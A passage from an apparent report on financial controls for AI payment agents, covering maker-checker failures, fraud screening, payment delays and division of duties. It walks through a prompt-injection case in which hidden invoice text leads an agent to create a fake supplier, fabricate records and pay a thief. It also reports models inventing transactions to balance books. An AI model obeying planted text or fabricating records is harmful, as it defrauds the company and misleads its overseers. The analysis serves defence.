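It would be easy to blame all this on the number of requests, but two errors at Citigroup happened at an ordinary human pace.

In August 2020, Citibank was handling a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. It meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest but sent them about $900 million, nearly all of it the bank's own money. According to the trial court's 2021 opinion, three people approved the payment. To pay the interest, staff had to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan and divert the principal to an internal account, which meant filling in three boxes on the form.

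- The maker, a contractor, filled in one box and thought that was enough.
- The second contractor saw the same form, shared the belief, and passed it.
- A Citibank manager gave the final approval, noting that the principal was going to the internal account.

A final warning showed that funds would leave the bank, but not how much. The interest was supposed to leave, so the warning looked normal.

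All three people agreed on the right plan but misunderstood the form in the same way, which is an example of correlated human error. The second and third checks added almost nothing because neither checker had any information that the maker lacked. A single line reading "$900 million will leave the bank" would probably have helped more than both checks.

Some of Revlon's lenders kept about $500 million that Citibank had paid them by mistake, and the trial court let them. An appeals court reversed that decision on 8 September 2022, according to Dickinson Law's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022). The court reasoned in part that the lenders should have suspected that full repayment was a mistake, because Revlon's debt had been trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar. By then, Citibank had spent two years in dispute over a payment that three people had approved. Dickinson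 Law also mentions five mistaken transfers, each of hundreds of millions of dollars, that had become public since 2014.

The other error was in April 2024, when Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported that an employee had entered the amount on a rarely used backup screen and hadn't deleted the 15 zeros already filled in. A second official, assigned to check the transaction before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. *Citi’s $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes* (Estrada, 2025) reports that a third employee caught it 90 minutes after it was posted.

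The third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances without looking at the transaction itself. An $81 trillion increase in a balance is much harder to miss than a row of extra zeros on a form.

Staff reversed the entry several hours later, and Citigroup reported it to two US regulators as a "near miss", according to CNBC's *Another ‘near miss’* (2025). The bank told Estrada that its preventive controls would have stopped a payment of that size. That is probably true, and it means the automatic controls, rather than its maker and checker, were protecting the bank. Citigroup had ten near misses of $1 billion or more that year.

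Nobody had to read 9,600 payments in either case. Pace wasn't the problem, so hiring enough people to check an AI agent's work would not have solved it. The same is true of the Citigroup trader who clicked past 711 warnings.

### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied a similar failure for two decades, mostly with airport baggage and medical scans in mind. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people look for dangerous items in images of luggage. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* recounts that when the researchers cut the share of bags containing a dangerous item from 50% to 1%, the proportion of dangerous items that people missed quadrupled.

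People miss very rare items even more often. In a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item, 30 of those kinds turned up less than 0.15% of the time. Players found only 27% of these rare items, compared with 92% of the items that turned up more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The pump company's agent gets 0.5% of matched invoices wrong, and any particular kind of error, such as a swapped bank account, would be much rarer.

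*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer "nothing there", by about 1.8 standard deviations. Their ability to tell a target from a non-target didn't reliably change, but they needed more convincing before they would object. Professionals such as radiologists did not reliably differ from novices.

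The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Comparing an invoice with an order also differs from searching a picture, because the checker knows where to look, which should help. But invoice checkers also seem likely to expect that the next item will be fine, and Anthropic's testers behaved as if they did.

Adding a person may not help. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and his colleagues later tried pairing searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly, and that neither raised detection of rare targets. However, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) notes that another laboratory found a benefit from a second reader.

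### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have used maker-checker controls for drugs for decades. One nurse prepares a dose and another confirms the drug, the amount and the patient. This is the closest thing to a field test of the control, because the errors and their consequences are real.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama, Maddox and Li, 2020) reviewed 13 studies and rated three as high quality. Only one of the three showed fewer errors with double-checking. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports an older trial with 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one. The rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the trial's researchers doubted that so small a difference mattered to patients.

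*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) helps to explain the poor results. The researchers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses to children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double-checks, but rarely independently. Usually the second nurse already had the first one's answer and only had to agree with it. These "primed" checks did no better than a single nurse, and the average double-check took 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If the checks had prevented errors at the older trial's rate, each prevented error would have taken over 120 hours of checking.

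Westbrook and colleagues also found fewer and less serious errors when nurses did a second check that the rules didn't require. Nurses may ask for help when something looks odd, and a check that somebody wants is probably a better check. They may also ask when the ward is quiet, in which case the extra time could explain the difference.

An audit of signatures would miss approvals given without a proper check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of why nurses skip checks or do them superficially, points out that a record of a completed check doesn't mean that anyone did it independently or with much thought. Heavy workloads, interruptions and a belief that the risk is low all make proper checks less likely, and all three would affect a person checking routine AI payments.

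### Are two people more honest than one?

Maker-checker also has to stop dishonest staff, who might use an agent to steal. Economists have used bribery games to test whether a second person helps.

Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 people play as bribers and officials for real money over ten rounds. A corrupt deal paid both the briber and the official but hurt outsiders by more than the two gained. Some officials decided alone, and others decided in pairs where either partner could veto the deal. Lone officials completed 25% of the possible deals. If paired officials had each been as corruptible as a lone official and had chosen independently, they would have completed about 6%. Pairs actually completed 47% when each partner received the full bribe and 42% when they had to share it.

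The pairs could exchange messages when they disagreed, and they mostly used them to work out how to earn more. They were better than individuals at seeing that cooperating with the briber was profitable in the long run.

Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, put the second person on the briber's side instead. Adding that person made no difference in a single round but reduced bribes when the game was repeated. The two experiments differ too much to show which result a payables department should expect. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, which pools 87,771 decisions by nearly 11,000 people, fits Schikora's result better. Group members' behaviour became correlated over repeated rounds, and groups took 35.6% of the extra profit that lying made available, as the researchers explained in Scientific American.

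All of these players risked only a few euros, not prison or a career, so the games are a poor guide to how often colleagues steal together. They are better evidence that a veto isn't enough when the two people can talk, work together every day and would both gain.

### What human approval is still good for

Despite this record, companies have three decent reasons to keep some human approval, though the evidence for them varies in strength.

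Regulators and banks care most about accountability. If a person approved a payment, somebody can explain it and answer for it. None of these experiments tests whether accountability is worth having, but it may well be, since an AI agent can't be sued or dismissed. The approval has to involve a real decision, though, because someone who looked at a payment for three seconds can be named as its approver but can't explain it. A second check can weaken accountability if each person assumes that the other has looked, a problem that the research on oncology nurses also raises.

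The case for human judgment on unusual items is stronger. The employee who noticed the impossible balance didn't need a rule about trillions of dollars. When the seal supplier's invoice is ambiguous, the supervisor can call and ask. The search experiments are mildly encouraging, since people could still recognise a rare target and mainly became less ready to report it. However, no study cited here compares people with AI agents on unusual invoices, and the agent might be right more often.

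The experiments bear most directly on deterrence, and their results are mixed. Some would-be thieves surely give up because a colleague will see the payment. But a thief has less to fear from a familiar colleague who approves 97% of the payments they review. The sensible response is to pick a checker from another department who gains nothing from the payment.

### Approving plans, payees and rules

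A company can get more from its checkers by giving them decisions that cover many payments. Approving a new supplier's bank details settles where the money goes for every later invoice from that supplier. Reviewing a change to the agent's instructions, model or limits may prevent the same error in all 9,600 payments. Nobody at Knight Capital reviewed the software installation that ruined the company.

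Payment plans work in a similar way. Each morning, the approver might see a page like this:

- 4,800 invoices from 1,130 suppliers, $19.2 million in total, 4% more than the same day last month
- 11 suppliers due to receive more than three times their usual amount
- 7 suppliers the company has never paid before

An ordinary program should compile the page from the ledger and the supplier list. If the agent writes the page and has been deceived, it can describe a theft as a routine payment run.

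In the Revlon case, the manager approved a correct plan, but the system carried out a different one. So the payment system has to compare each payment with the approved plan and refuse anything outside it. The approver also has to see what will actually leave the bank. An approval should expire at the end of the day so nobody can use it for the next day's payments.

There is little direct evidence for approving plans. Anthropic's users rejected 39% of plans, which at least suggests that they read them, but nobody has measured how many bad payment plans a finance manager would catch. A more persuasive argument is that a manager can spend 20 minutes on a one-page plan, but not on each of 4,800 invoices. But one careless approval now releases $19.2 million, so the hard limits on each payment and payee have to stay in force.

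### Sending people only the exceptions

The company can let matched, ordinary invoices through and send people only those that fail a test, for example because the delivery record is missing or the price is unusual. This saves time and makes errors more common among the invoices people check, which the search experiments suggest matters just as much.

Suppose the agent makes 9,600 payments and gets 48 of them (0.5%) wrong. A reviewer who reads them all finds an error about once in every 200 payments. If automatic tests instead select 96 payments for review, and these include 24 of the 48 errors, one in four is wrong. Finding errors that often gives the reviewer a reason to keep looking. The other 24 errors go out without a person seeing them, so the number missed depends on how good the tests are.

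Evidence from hospitals gives some support for checking selectively. *Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of Italian wards for newborns, found that wards that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs detected more errors than wards that double-checked all drugs. The wards were in different hospitals, and some may have detected more errors because they made more. But the result fits the advice of a US medication safety institute to use double-checks selectively so that they don't become a ritual.

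Claude Code already has a version of this. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent normally looks for another way, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, according to Anthropic. That would be too lenient for payments, because a company wouldn't want an agent to try two more routes after the system refused to pay an unfamiliar bank account. The first blocked payment should usually go to a person.

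### Making each check independent

Most double-checks in the hospital study failed because the second nurse started from the first nurse's answer. An approval screen that shows the agent's proposed payment next to a green button has the same flaw, because the checker sees $18,400, a supplier's name and a fluent explanation, and only has to agree.

A better screen shows the supplier's original invoice, the order and the warehouse's delivery record, and has a field where the checker enters the amount the company owes. The agent's figure appears only after the checker has entered this amount. If the two differ, the system holds the payment. Bank details should come from the supplier list, not from the invoice.

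Hiding the agent's explanation from the approver at first also makes sense. Anthropic removes the agent's own words before its classifier judges an action, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. In tests, the classifier performed worse when it was given the agent's messages and the results of the agent's actions. People may be harder to persuade than a classifier, but relying on that would be optimistic.

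None of these studies tested blind entry on invoices. The support for it comes from the failure of primed checks and from Citigroup's third employee, who worked from different data. Entering an answer before seeing the agent's might take four minutes an item instead of two, which is practical for 96 exceptions but not for 9,600 payments.

### Planting errors and limiting the load

Airports project fake guns and explosives into the X-ray images of real bags, and tell the screener afterwards that it was a test. They do this mainly to train screeners and monitor their performance. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones.

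In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and a T appeared in 10% of the displays. Adding 50 displays that all contained a T, spread among 250 real ones, helped the students find more of the real Ts. False alarms hardly changed. Later experiments suggest that the planted targets worked by making Ts seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less.

The benefit didn't extend far beyond the planted type. When people looked for both Ts and Os, the benefit for each letter depended on how often that letter was planted. Checkers at a company that plants only wrong amounts may therefore get good at catching those and still miss swapped bank accounts. The company should vary the planted errors and base them on ones that its agent or fraudsters have actually produced.

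That experiment also used many planted displays, one in six, which raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. One fake invoice a month would roughly measure a checker's attention but would be unlikely to improve it. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also provides some evidence against planting, reporting that it did no better than having two people screen each scan.

Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the right answer after every item made them more reluctant to report rare targets, presumably because most of the messages confirmed that nothing was there. So the company should tell checkers about a planted error straight away, but not congratulate them after each ordinary approval. Rewards may also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal,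 although rarity still had the stronger effect. The payment system also has to recognise planted invoices and block payment even if everyone approves them.

Capping each checker's load is the easiest change to make but has the least direct support. The main argument for it is the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test, which may partly reflect which testers clicked fastest. Workload is also among the reasons nurses skip checks. But more time per item isn't enough by itself. Forcing people to slow down didn't help them find more of the rare targets, and time limits made no reliable difference in the pooled studies. A cap is worth having alongside the other changes, but on its own it would leave checkers still expecting every invoice to be fine.

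### Three checkers instead of forty

This example uses invented figures for a day's work at the company with 9,600 payments. Each checker spends at most four hours a day reviewing and the rest on other work.

| What a person reviews | Items a day | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment plans | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| New suppliers and changed bank details | 15 | 12 | 180 |
| Changes to the agent's rules or limits | 1 | 30 | 30 |
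| Exceptions (1% of payments) | 96 | 4 | 384 |
| Planted errors | 20 | 4 | 80 |
| Total | 134 | | 714 |

That is just under 12 hours, or three checkers with about 45 items each. The number of checkers depends heavily on the exception rate. At 5%, with planted errors in the same proportion, the company would need 11 checkers.

The seal invoice from the pump company would be one of the 96, because $18,400 is more than this agent may pay alone. A person has already approved the supplier's bank details. Suppose 250 seals have arrived, but the agent has misread the invoice and prepared a payment for all 400. The checker reads the invoice and the delivery record, enters $11,500, and then sees the agent's $18,400. The system holds the payment while someone calls the supplier.

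The three checkers would catch fewer errors than 40 attentive ones. If the automatic tests flag 24 of the 48 bad payments and the three checkers recognise 70% of those, they would stop about 17. In the search experiments, people typically missed 30% to 40% of rare targets, so 40 people reading everything with the same miss rate would stop around 30. If those 40 became as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, they would stop six or seven.

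Forty checkers would be hard to justify for routine payments even if they caught every error. At $60 an hour, they cost $19,200 a day. If the average payment is $4,000 and the company permanently loses 10% of each bad one, the 48 errors also cost $19,200, so the company would only break even. Three checkers cost $714 in review time and stop 17 errors that would have cost $6,800. The remaining 31 errors still cost about $12,400 a day, and improving the automatic tests is probably the cheapest way to reduce that.

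Maker-checker is still useful when a second person independently decides who gets paid, what the agent may do and which unusual payments go through. A person can still take time over those decisions and explain them later. A second signature on routine payments no longer protects much money, and a company that counts it as a control will think it is safer than it is.

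## Screening and delaying payments automatically

The three checkers in the last example see only the payments that automatic tests select for them. Banks run the same kind of test on card payments and transfers, and they have found it hard to detect rare frauds without also stopping many honest payers.

### From data to a decision

A bank has a fraction of a second to decide on a card payment or an instant transfer. A program first collects what the bank knows about the request. Some of this describes the payment, such as the amount, whether the customer has paid this payee before, and how much has left the account in the past hour (the figure a velocity limit uses). Some describes the sender, including the device, its location, the time of day and the rhythm of the typing. The rest describes the receiving account. If someone opened it last week and 30 strangers have paid into it since,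 it may be a mule account, which criminals use to collect stolen money and move it on.

A statistical model gives each payment a risk score, ideally an estimate of the probability of fraud. The bank trains the model on past payments that it has labelled as genuine or fraudulent. Based on the score, the bank approves the payment, refuses it, or holds it while somebody checks. It might approve a payment with a 0.01% chance of fraud, refuse one with a 60% chance, and hold one with a 3% chance while it calls the customer.

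The amount should affect the decision too. If p is the probability of fraud, L is the loss if the payment is fraudulent, and c is the cost of disturbing an honest customer, it is worth stopping a payment when:

p × L > (1 − p) × c

Suppose c is £10. A £20 purchase is then worth stopping only if the chance of fraud is above one in three, but for an £18,000 transfer, a chance of one in 1,800 is enough.

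The labels are a weak point, because banks hear about some frauds very late. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), commissioned by the UK's payments regulator, cites evidence that victims of investment scams may take 18 months on average to report them. (APP stands for authorised push payment, a transfer the account holder makes.) A model trained on last month's payments therefore treats many scams as genuine. A refused payment is also hard to label, since the bank may never find out whether it was genuine.

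### One fraud in 57 alerts

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 100 are fraudulent. If its system catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments, it will flag 90 fraudulent payments and about 5,000 genuine ones.

- Frauds flagged: 90% of 100, or 90
- Genuine payments flagged: 0.5% of 999,900, or about 5,000
- Total alerts: about 5,090, of which 1.8% are frauds

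So 98% of the alerts are false positives, because there are 10,000 payments for every fraud. That fraud rate is realistic. Frontier Economics found that scams took £116 of every £1 million sent over Faster Payments, the UK's instant payment system, after October 2024.

If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alert, the 5,090 alerts take 424 hours. The reviewer would find fewer than two real frauds per eight-hour day, and so would be prone to miss some, as the people in the search experiments did.

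At £45 an hour, reviewers' time costs about £212 for each fraud found. The average UK card fraud case is £158, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, so reviewing these alerts by hand would cost more than it saved. A fake or altered invoice costs a UK victim about £17,900 on average, which easily justifies a review. A bank should probably let software decide on small card payments and save its reviewers for large transfers.

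The bank can reduce alerts by raising the score at which it flags a payment, but it misses more frauds. In this table the detection rates are invented, and each genuine payment flagged costs £10.

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Genuine payments flagged | Fraud as share of alerts | Total cost if a fraud averages £2,000 | Total cost if a fraud averages £18,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 95 | 20,000 | 0.5% | £210,000 | £290,000 |
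| Low | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | £70,000 | £230,000 |
| High | 70 | 500 | 12% | £65,000 | £545,000 |
| Very high | 40 | 50 | 44% | £120,500 | £1,080,500 |

The high threshold is slightly cheaper than the low one for the smaller frauds, but costs more than twice as much for the larger ones. The choice also depends on who bears the losses, because a bank that doesn't have to refund victims has little reason to prevent them. A bank that ignores its customers' inconvenience will flag too many payments.

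### What British banks catch

In 2025, UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 that thieves tried to take through unauthorised fraud, in which someone other than the account holder makes the payment. The banks stopped £1.68 billion in total, according to UK Finance, but thieves still took £703 million, including £595 million through cards.

Card losses barely changed from 2024, but the number of cases rose by 11%. The average loss per case has fallen from £410 in 2015 to £158, which UK Finance attributes partly to one-time passcodes and stronger identity checks. Thieves may also have learned that small payments attract less scrutiny.

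Authorised fraud, in which a criminal tricks the account holder into paying, is harder to detect. The real customer is using their own phone at an ordinary hour, so nothing about the sender looks suspicious. Reported losses from this type of fraud rose by 19% to £576 million.

Businesses are particularly exposed to invoice fraud, in which criminals trick a victim into paying a genuine bill into the wrong account. Businesses lost £28 million of the £41.3 million stolen this way in 2025, and got back only £10.6 million, or 38%. UK Finance points out that businesses regularly make large payments, so a fraudulent one stands out less.

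In October 2024, the UK began requiring banks to refund most individual scam victims up to £85,000, which gave banks a stronger reason to invest in screening. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams sent over Faster Payments was 21% lower after that month than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. This seems to contradict the rise in authorised fraud.

The two figures measure different things. Frontier Economics dated each scam by when the victim paid and left out any that took more than six months to report. UK Finance dates each scam by when the bank closed the claim, and also includes business and international payments. UK Finance fairly objected that the Frontier Economics evaluation would under-report investment and romance scams, which victims discover slowly. But when Frontier Economics dated its claims in a similar way to UK Finance and left out investment scams, the two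 sets of figures broadly agreed. The fall in quickly discovered scams is therefore probably real, but the trend in investment scams is still uncertain.

It is less certain that better screening caused the fall. The banks with the highest fraud rates improved most, which fits the theory that the new liability made them act, but unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own. Losses on international transfers, which the refund rule doesn't cover, rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. If that rise came from criminals switching from domestic transfers, it would cancel more than half of the gain.

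Frontier Economics reports that payment firms didn't provide comparable data on how many payments they held or how many of those were genuine, so there is no equivalent figure for false positives. One firm said it held more payments at first, but later flagged fewer genuine ones and resolved cases faster.

An operation in Singapore gives a rough idea of what better targeting can achieve. Over two months, police and five banks warned more than 3,300 flagged customers and stopped over 600 scam attempts worth more than S$38 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Anti-Scam Centre And Five Banks Collaborate To Foil Over 600 Scam Attempts* (2026). That is nearly one attempt stopped for every five customers warned, about ten times the rate in the example. The other warnings weren't necessarily all false positives, because some customers who ignored them may also have been victims.

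### Checking the payee's name

Since 9 October 2025, European banks have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer sends a transfer in euros. The bank tells the customer whether the names match, and the customer can still send the transfer if they don't.

Many honest payments fail the check. In Luxembourg, 60% of checks gave a full match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, and the remaining 7% could not be completed, according to *Verification of Payee* by ABBL, the country's banking association. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* reports that in France, 80% of checks on 180 million transactions gave a full or partial match in the first month. The warnings had little effect on the total number of transfers.

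Most of these mismatches must be innocent. If one transfer in 10,000 is fraudulent and every fraud fails the check, Luxembourg's 14% failure rate would mean 1,400 failures for each fraud. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* lists causes such as companies that trade under several names, systems that cut long names short, and accounts that collect money for someone else.

The best sign of a benefit so far is a survey in Latvia. *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* (Latvijas Banka, 2026) reports that 68% of people had noticed the check, and half of those said it had helped prevent incorrect transfers. Latvijas Banka, the country's central bank, runs one of the checking services, so it has an interest in the result. The survey also doesn't separate fraud from typing errors.

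Britain has used name checks for longer, and they now cover about 99% of Faster Payments. Scams that redirect a payment to the wrong account caused over half of authorised losses in 2020 but under a quarter in 2025. Losses to scams in which the victim pays the person they meant to pay, such as a fake investment adviser, rose by 35% in 2025. UK Finance notes that name checks can help against redirected payments, but that people who trust the payee tend to ignore warnings. The loss figures fit that explanation, although customer education probably helped too.

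A swapped bank account on a supplier's invoice is a redirection, so the pump company should use the check. Its payment system, rather than the agent, should act on the result and hold any payment that isn't a full match. Once a person has confirmed that a mismatch is innocent, the company can record the supplier's registered name so that the supplier's payments aren't held every month. EU rules let businesses opt out of the check when they send payments in a batch, but a company whose agent prepares those batches shouldn't opt out.

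### Using a delay to give people time

Delaying a payment restores some of the time that instant payments removed, and people can do much more with that time before the money has gone than after. Frontier Economics found that the victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of the claims they had to refund.

Since 30 October 2024, UK banks have been allowed to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days. Under the draft of the UK government's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), if a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank must establish reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of Tuesday, and can then hold the payment until the end of Friday.

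The FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) says a bank needs an objective factual basis for suspicion before it delays a payment. An unusual payment justifies asking questions but isn't necessarily suspicious. The bank must tell the customer about the delay and pay any interest or charges the delay directly causes, such as a late fee, but not wider losses such as a missed investment.

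Delaying a payment can work better than refusing it, because a victim who trusts the fraudster may respond to a refusal by paying through another bank. During the delay, staff can try to talk the victim out of paying.

The UK power applies only when the bank suspects that someone other than the payer has been dishonest. The bank may hold a payment prompted by an instruction that a fraudster hid in an invoice, provided it finds grounds for suspicion. The power doesn't cover a payment for 400 seals instead of 250 because the agent misread "kit", since nobody has been dishonest. It also excludes card payments that the seller initiates. The company therefore needs its own delay to catch the agent's mistakes.

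Singapore uses a fixed rule that applies even when a transfer doesn't look suspicious. Since 15 October 2025, seven major banks have held or rejected digital transfers that would take more than half of an account's balance within a day. A held transfer goes through after 24 hours. *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025), from the country's banking association, ABS, explains that the rule covers personal accounts with at least S$50,000. A lower minimum could cause too many false alerts. Regular standing payments and some bills are exempt, but customers can't approve other payees in advance. Singapore also makes banks block high-risk activities for 12 hours after a customer activates a new digital security token, the login tool a thief would need.

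A thief who knows the rule can still take just under half of the balance at once. If the account held S$100,000, the owner would have a day to save the other S$50,000.

### What delays achieve and cost

Scam losses in Singapore fell by 17.9% to S$410.6 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026). The holds may have contributed, but the number of cases was already falling before they began, and the police credit many measures without singling out the holds.

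Losses to business email fraud, in which criminals pose as suppliers or managers, nearly tripled to S$57.3 million. The holds don't cover business accounts, so criminals may have shifted to targeting businesses. But there were only 262 cases, so a few very large thefts could explain much of the increase.

Evidence from Britain doesn't isolate the effect of delays either. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that its losses were about 50% below forecast after it began holding risky payments. But the firm had made the forecast itself, and it had also added new models, warnings and customer education. In a 2024 consultation, the FCA said it planned to track delays and compare the results with data from before the power to delay payments existed. Nearly two years later, payment firms hadn't provided comparable figures for the evaluation.

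Automatic holds also delay legitimate payments. Singapore's rule can hold a transfer to a customer's own account at another bank, because the sending bank can't see who owns the receiving account. Fintech News Singapore reports that people complained about this and other delays in letters to The Straits Times. In Britain, payment firms worried most about businesses, since holding a large payment can delay wages, supplies or a property purchase. But Frontier Economics reports that the UK's financial ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays. Many customers may accept a delay when somebody explains it, or may not bother to complain.

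By contrast, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant transfers in euros to reach the payee within ten seconds, at any hour. Software can calculate a risk score in that time, but staff can't call the customer, so the bank has to approve or refuse a doubtful payment that it would otherwise have held. Refusing more of these payments annoys honest customers, but the bank can't easily reverse a payment it approves by mistake.

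The ten seconds start only when the bank receives the order, so a company can avoid much of this problem by holding the payment in its own system for as long as it likes before sending the order. It can also choose an ordinary transfer or ask its bank to cap instant ones, since the regulation requires banks to offer such a limit.

### When the payer is an AI agent

An agent changes much of what the bank knows about the sender, and its activity can look much like that of a thief's script. An agent that sends payments through a software connection has no typing rhythm. It may run on a rented server hundreds of miles from the company and pay 600 invoices in half an hour at 3 a.m.

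Suppose agents send 2% of the million payments in the earlier example, and the bank's system wrongly flags 30% of those. That adds about 6,000 alerts. The total more than doubles to about 11,000, and the share that are frauds drops to 0.8%. If the bank responds by ignoring the sender's behaviour whenever the sender claims to be an agent, a thief can avoid that check by making the same claim.

This analysis is mostly reasoning from how the systems work. UK Finance divides authorised fraud by channel into branch, internet, telephone and mobile banking, so its figures can't show how agents affect detection.

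The nearest precedent is open banking, in which a customer lets another company's app start payments from their bank account. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that it struggled to make its controls as strong for these payments as for others because it couldn't see some of the key signs of risk. Another firm made customers use a card reader when they first paid a merchant this way, and the share of payments completed fell by about ten percentage points. A card reader would stop an agent until a person stepped in, which is too much trouble for a $40 subscription but sensible for a payment to a new supplier.

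A bank or seller can recognise an agent more reliably by a digital signature than by its behaviour. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, an agent signs its requests so that a seller can distinguish it from an unknown bot.

Signatures should reduce false positives, but they do little to stop a deceived agent from paying the wrong person. If hidden white text on an invoice tricks the pump company's agent into paying a thief, the signature will still be genuine. The bank then has to rely on its other data. For example, a week-old account that collects money from strangers is suspicious no matter who pays into it.

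The bank can also compare each agent with its own past behaviour. A payables agent may be more regular than a person, which would make a new payee or an odd amount easier to notice. Approving payments in advance may also reduce fraud. Variable recurring payments, in which a customer approves a series of payments once, within set limits, have less fraud than single immediate payments, according to Open Banking (2026), the body behind the UK scheme. However, many of them move money between a customer's own accounts, which may explain the difference.

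Agents can also make delays less effective. Singapore's banks announce a hold in the app or website that the customer used to make the transfer. If an agent made the transfer, it may be the only one to read the notice. A bank that asks "Are you sure you know this payee?" could get a fluent answer from the agent that the fraudster has just deceived. The warning needs to reach a person through a channel the agent can't read or answer, such as a call to a number the bank already has.

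### Which payments to delay

A company should delay a payment when it would be hard to reverse and is either going to a new account or unusually large. On the last working day of the month, the pump company's agent has 66 payments to make, worth $79,200. The company might sort them like this:

| Payment | Number | Value | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card purchase that the company can dispute | 5 | $1,400 | Pay at once |
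| Transfer to an established supplier, for a normal amount | 54 | $62,300 | Pay at once |
| Transfer to an established supplier, for more than three times the usual amount | 4 | $8,800 | Hold until a person compares it with the order |
| Transfer to an account that the supplier changed in the past 30 days | 2 | $4,300 | Hold until a person calls the supplier |
| Transfer to a new supplier | 1 | $2,400 | Hold until a person calls the supplier |

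The company makes 59 of the 66 payments immediately and holds the other seven, worth $15,500. Staff spend 52 minutes checking those seven, at 12 minutes for each call and four for each comparison.

The holds are worthwhile because the risk is concentrated in these payments. Suppose 1% of changed bank details are fraudulent and the company would lose 62% of the money, the share British businesses lost to invoice fraud. The expected loss on a $2,150 payment is then about $13. The call costs $12 at the supervisor's rate and also protects every later invoice from that supplier. For an ordinary payment to an established supplier, with a one in 10,000 chance of fraud, the expected loss is about seven cents.

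The company already starts the batch two days early to keep its velocity limit low, and this also leaves time for the holds. Unlike Singapore's holds, these shouldn't expire automatically, because a payment that nobody has checked is as risky after 24 hours as it was before. If nobody has dealt with a held payment by the next morning, the system should alert a second person.

The rule also needs a test for the whole batch. If someone corrupts the supplier file, all 61 transfers could have new bank details on the same morning, and calling every supplier would take over 12 hours. If the bank details of more than, say, five established suppliers have changed since the last run, the system should hold the entire batch until somebody finds out why.

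## Dividing duties among AI agents

Segregation of duties keeps paying separate from checking. For example, calling a supplier to confirm a changed bank account protects the company only if the agent making the payment can't record the call itself. A company can easily lose this separation by accident, because the quickest way to get an agent working is to give it every login it might need.

### One agent with every login

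Suppose the pump company gives a single agent access to its e-mail, purchasing system, ledger and bank account. A thief e-mails the company an invoice for $2,400 from Harbour Seals, a supplier that doesn't exist. The message contains hidden instructions for any AI assistant to complete the supplier's registration.

1. The agent adds Harbour Seals to the supplier list, with the thief's bank account.
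2. The purchasing system won't accept an invoice without an order, so the agent raises one for 50 seals.
3. It records that the seals have arrived.
4. It enters the invoice, which now matches the order and the delivery, and approves it.
5. It pays. The bank's name check finds a full match, because the thief opened the account in that name.
6. At the end of the month it compares the bank statement with the ledger and finds nothing to explain.

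When the same AI agent writes all the documents for a payment below a $2,500 limit, the documents agree because they have a single author. An AI with this much access can combine duties that financial controls have kept separate for decades under one identity, according to PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026).

An agent can also fabricate records when no one is trying to steal. If it mistakes a quotation for an invoice, it might create the missing purchase order and delivery record so that the documents match, much as some models in AccountingBench made up transactions to balance the books.

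### Stopping theft and catching mistakes

Companies divide duties to stop one party from stealing and to catch honest mistakes. The same colleague usually serves both purposes among human staff, but AI agents need a different control for each.

| Purpose | Different permissions | Different people | Different software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop theft by one party | Essential | Needed among those who control the agents | Helps if one planted text could deceive both agents |
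| Catch honest mistakes | No effect | Useful for unusual items | Useful if it works from other data or by another method |

Permissions are the main protection against theft. If the payment system refuses any release request from the agent that enters invoices, a thief who deceives that agent still can't use it to release a payment. An agent has no use for the money, so the threat comes from a person, either an outsider who writes what the agent reads or an employee who writes its instructions. If one employee controls both the entering agent and the approving agent, the company hasn't separated the two duties.

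Separate permissions don't catch honest mistakes, such as when the maker and checker agents both misread "kit". The checker can catch that error only if it interprets the term correctly when the maker does not.

### What separate agents may still share

The pump company could replace its single agent with five and gain very little, depending on what the five have in common.

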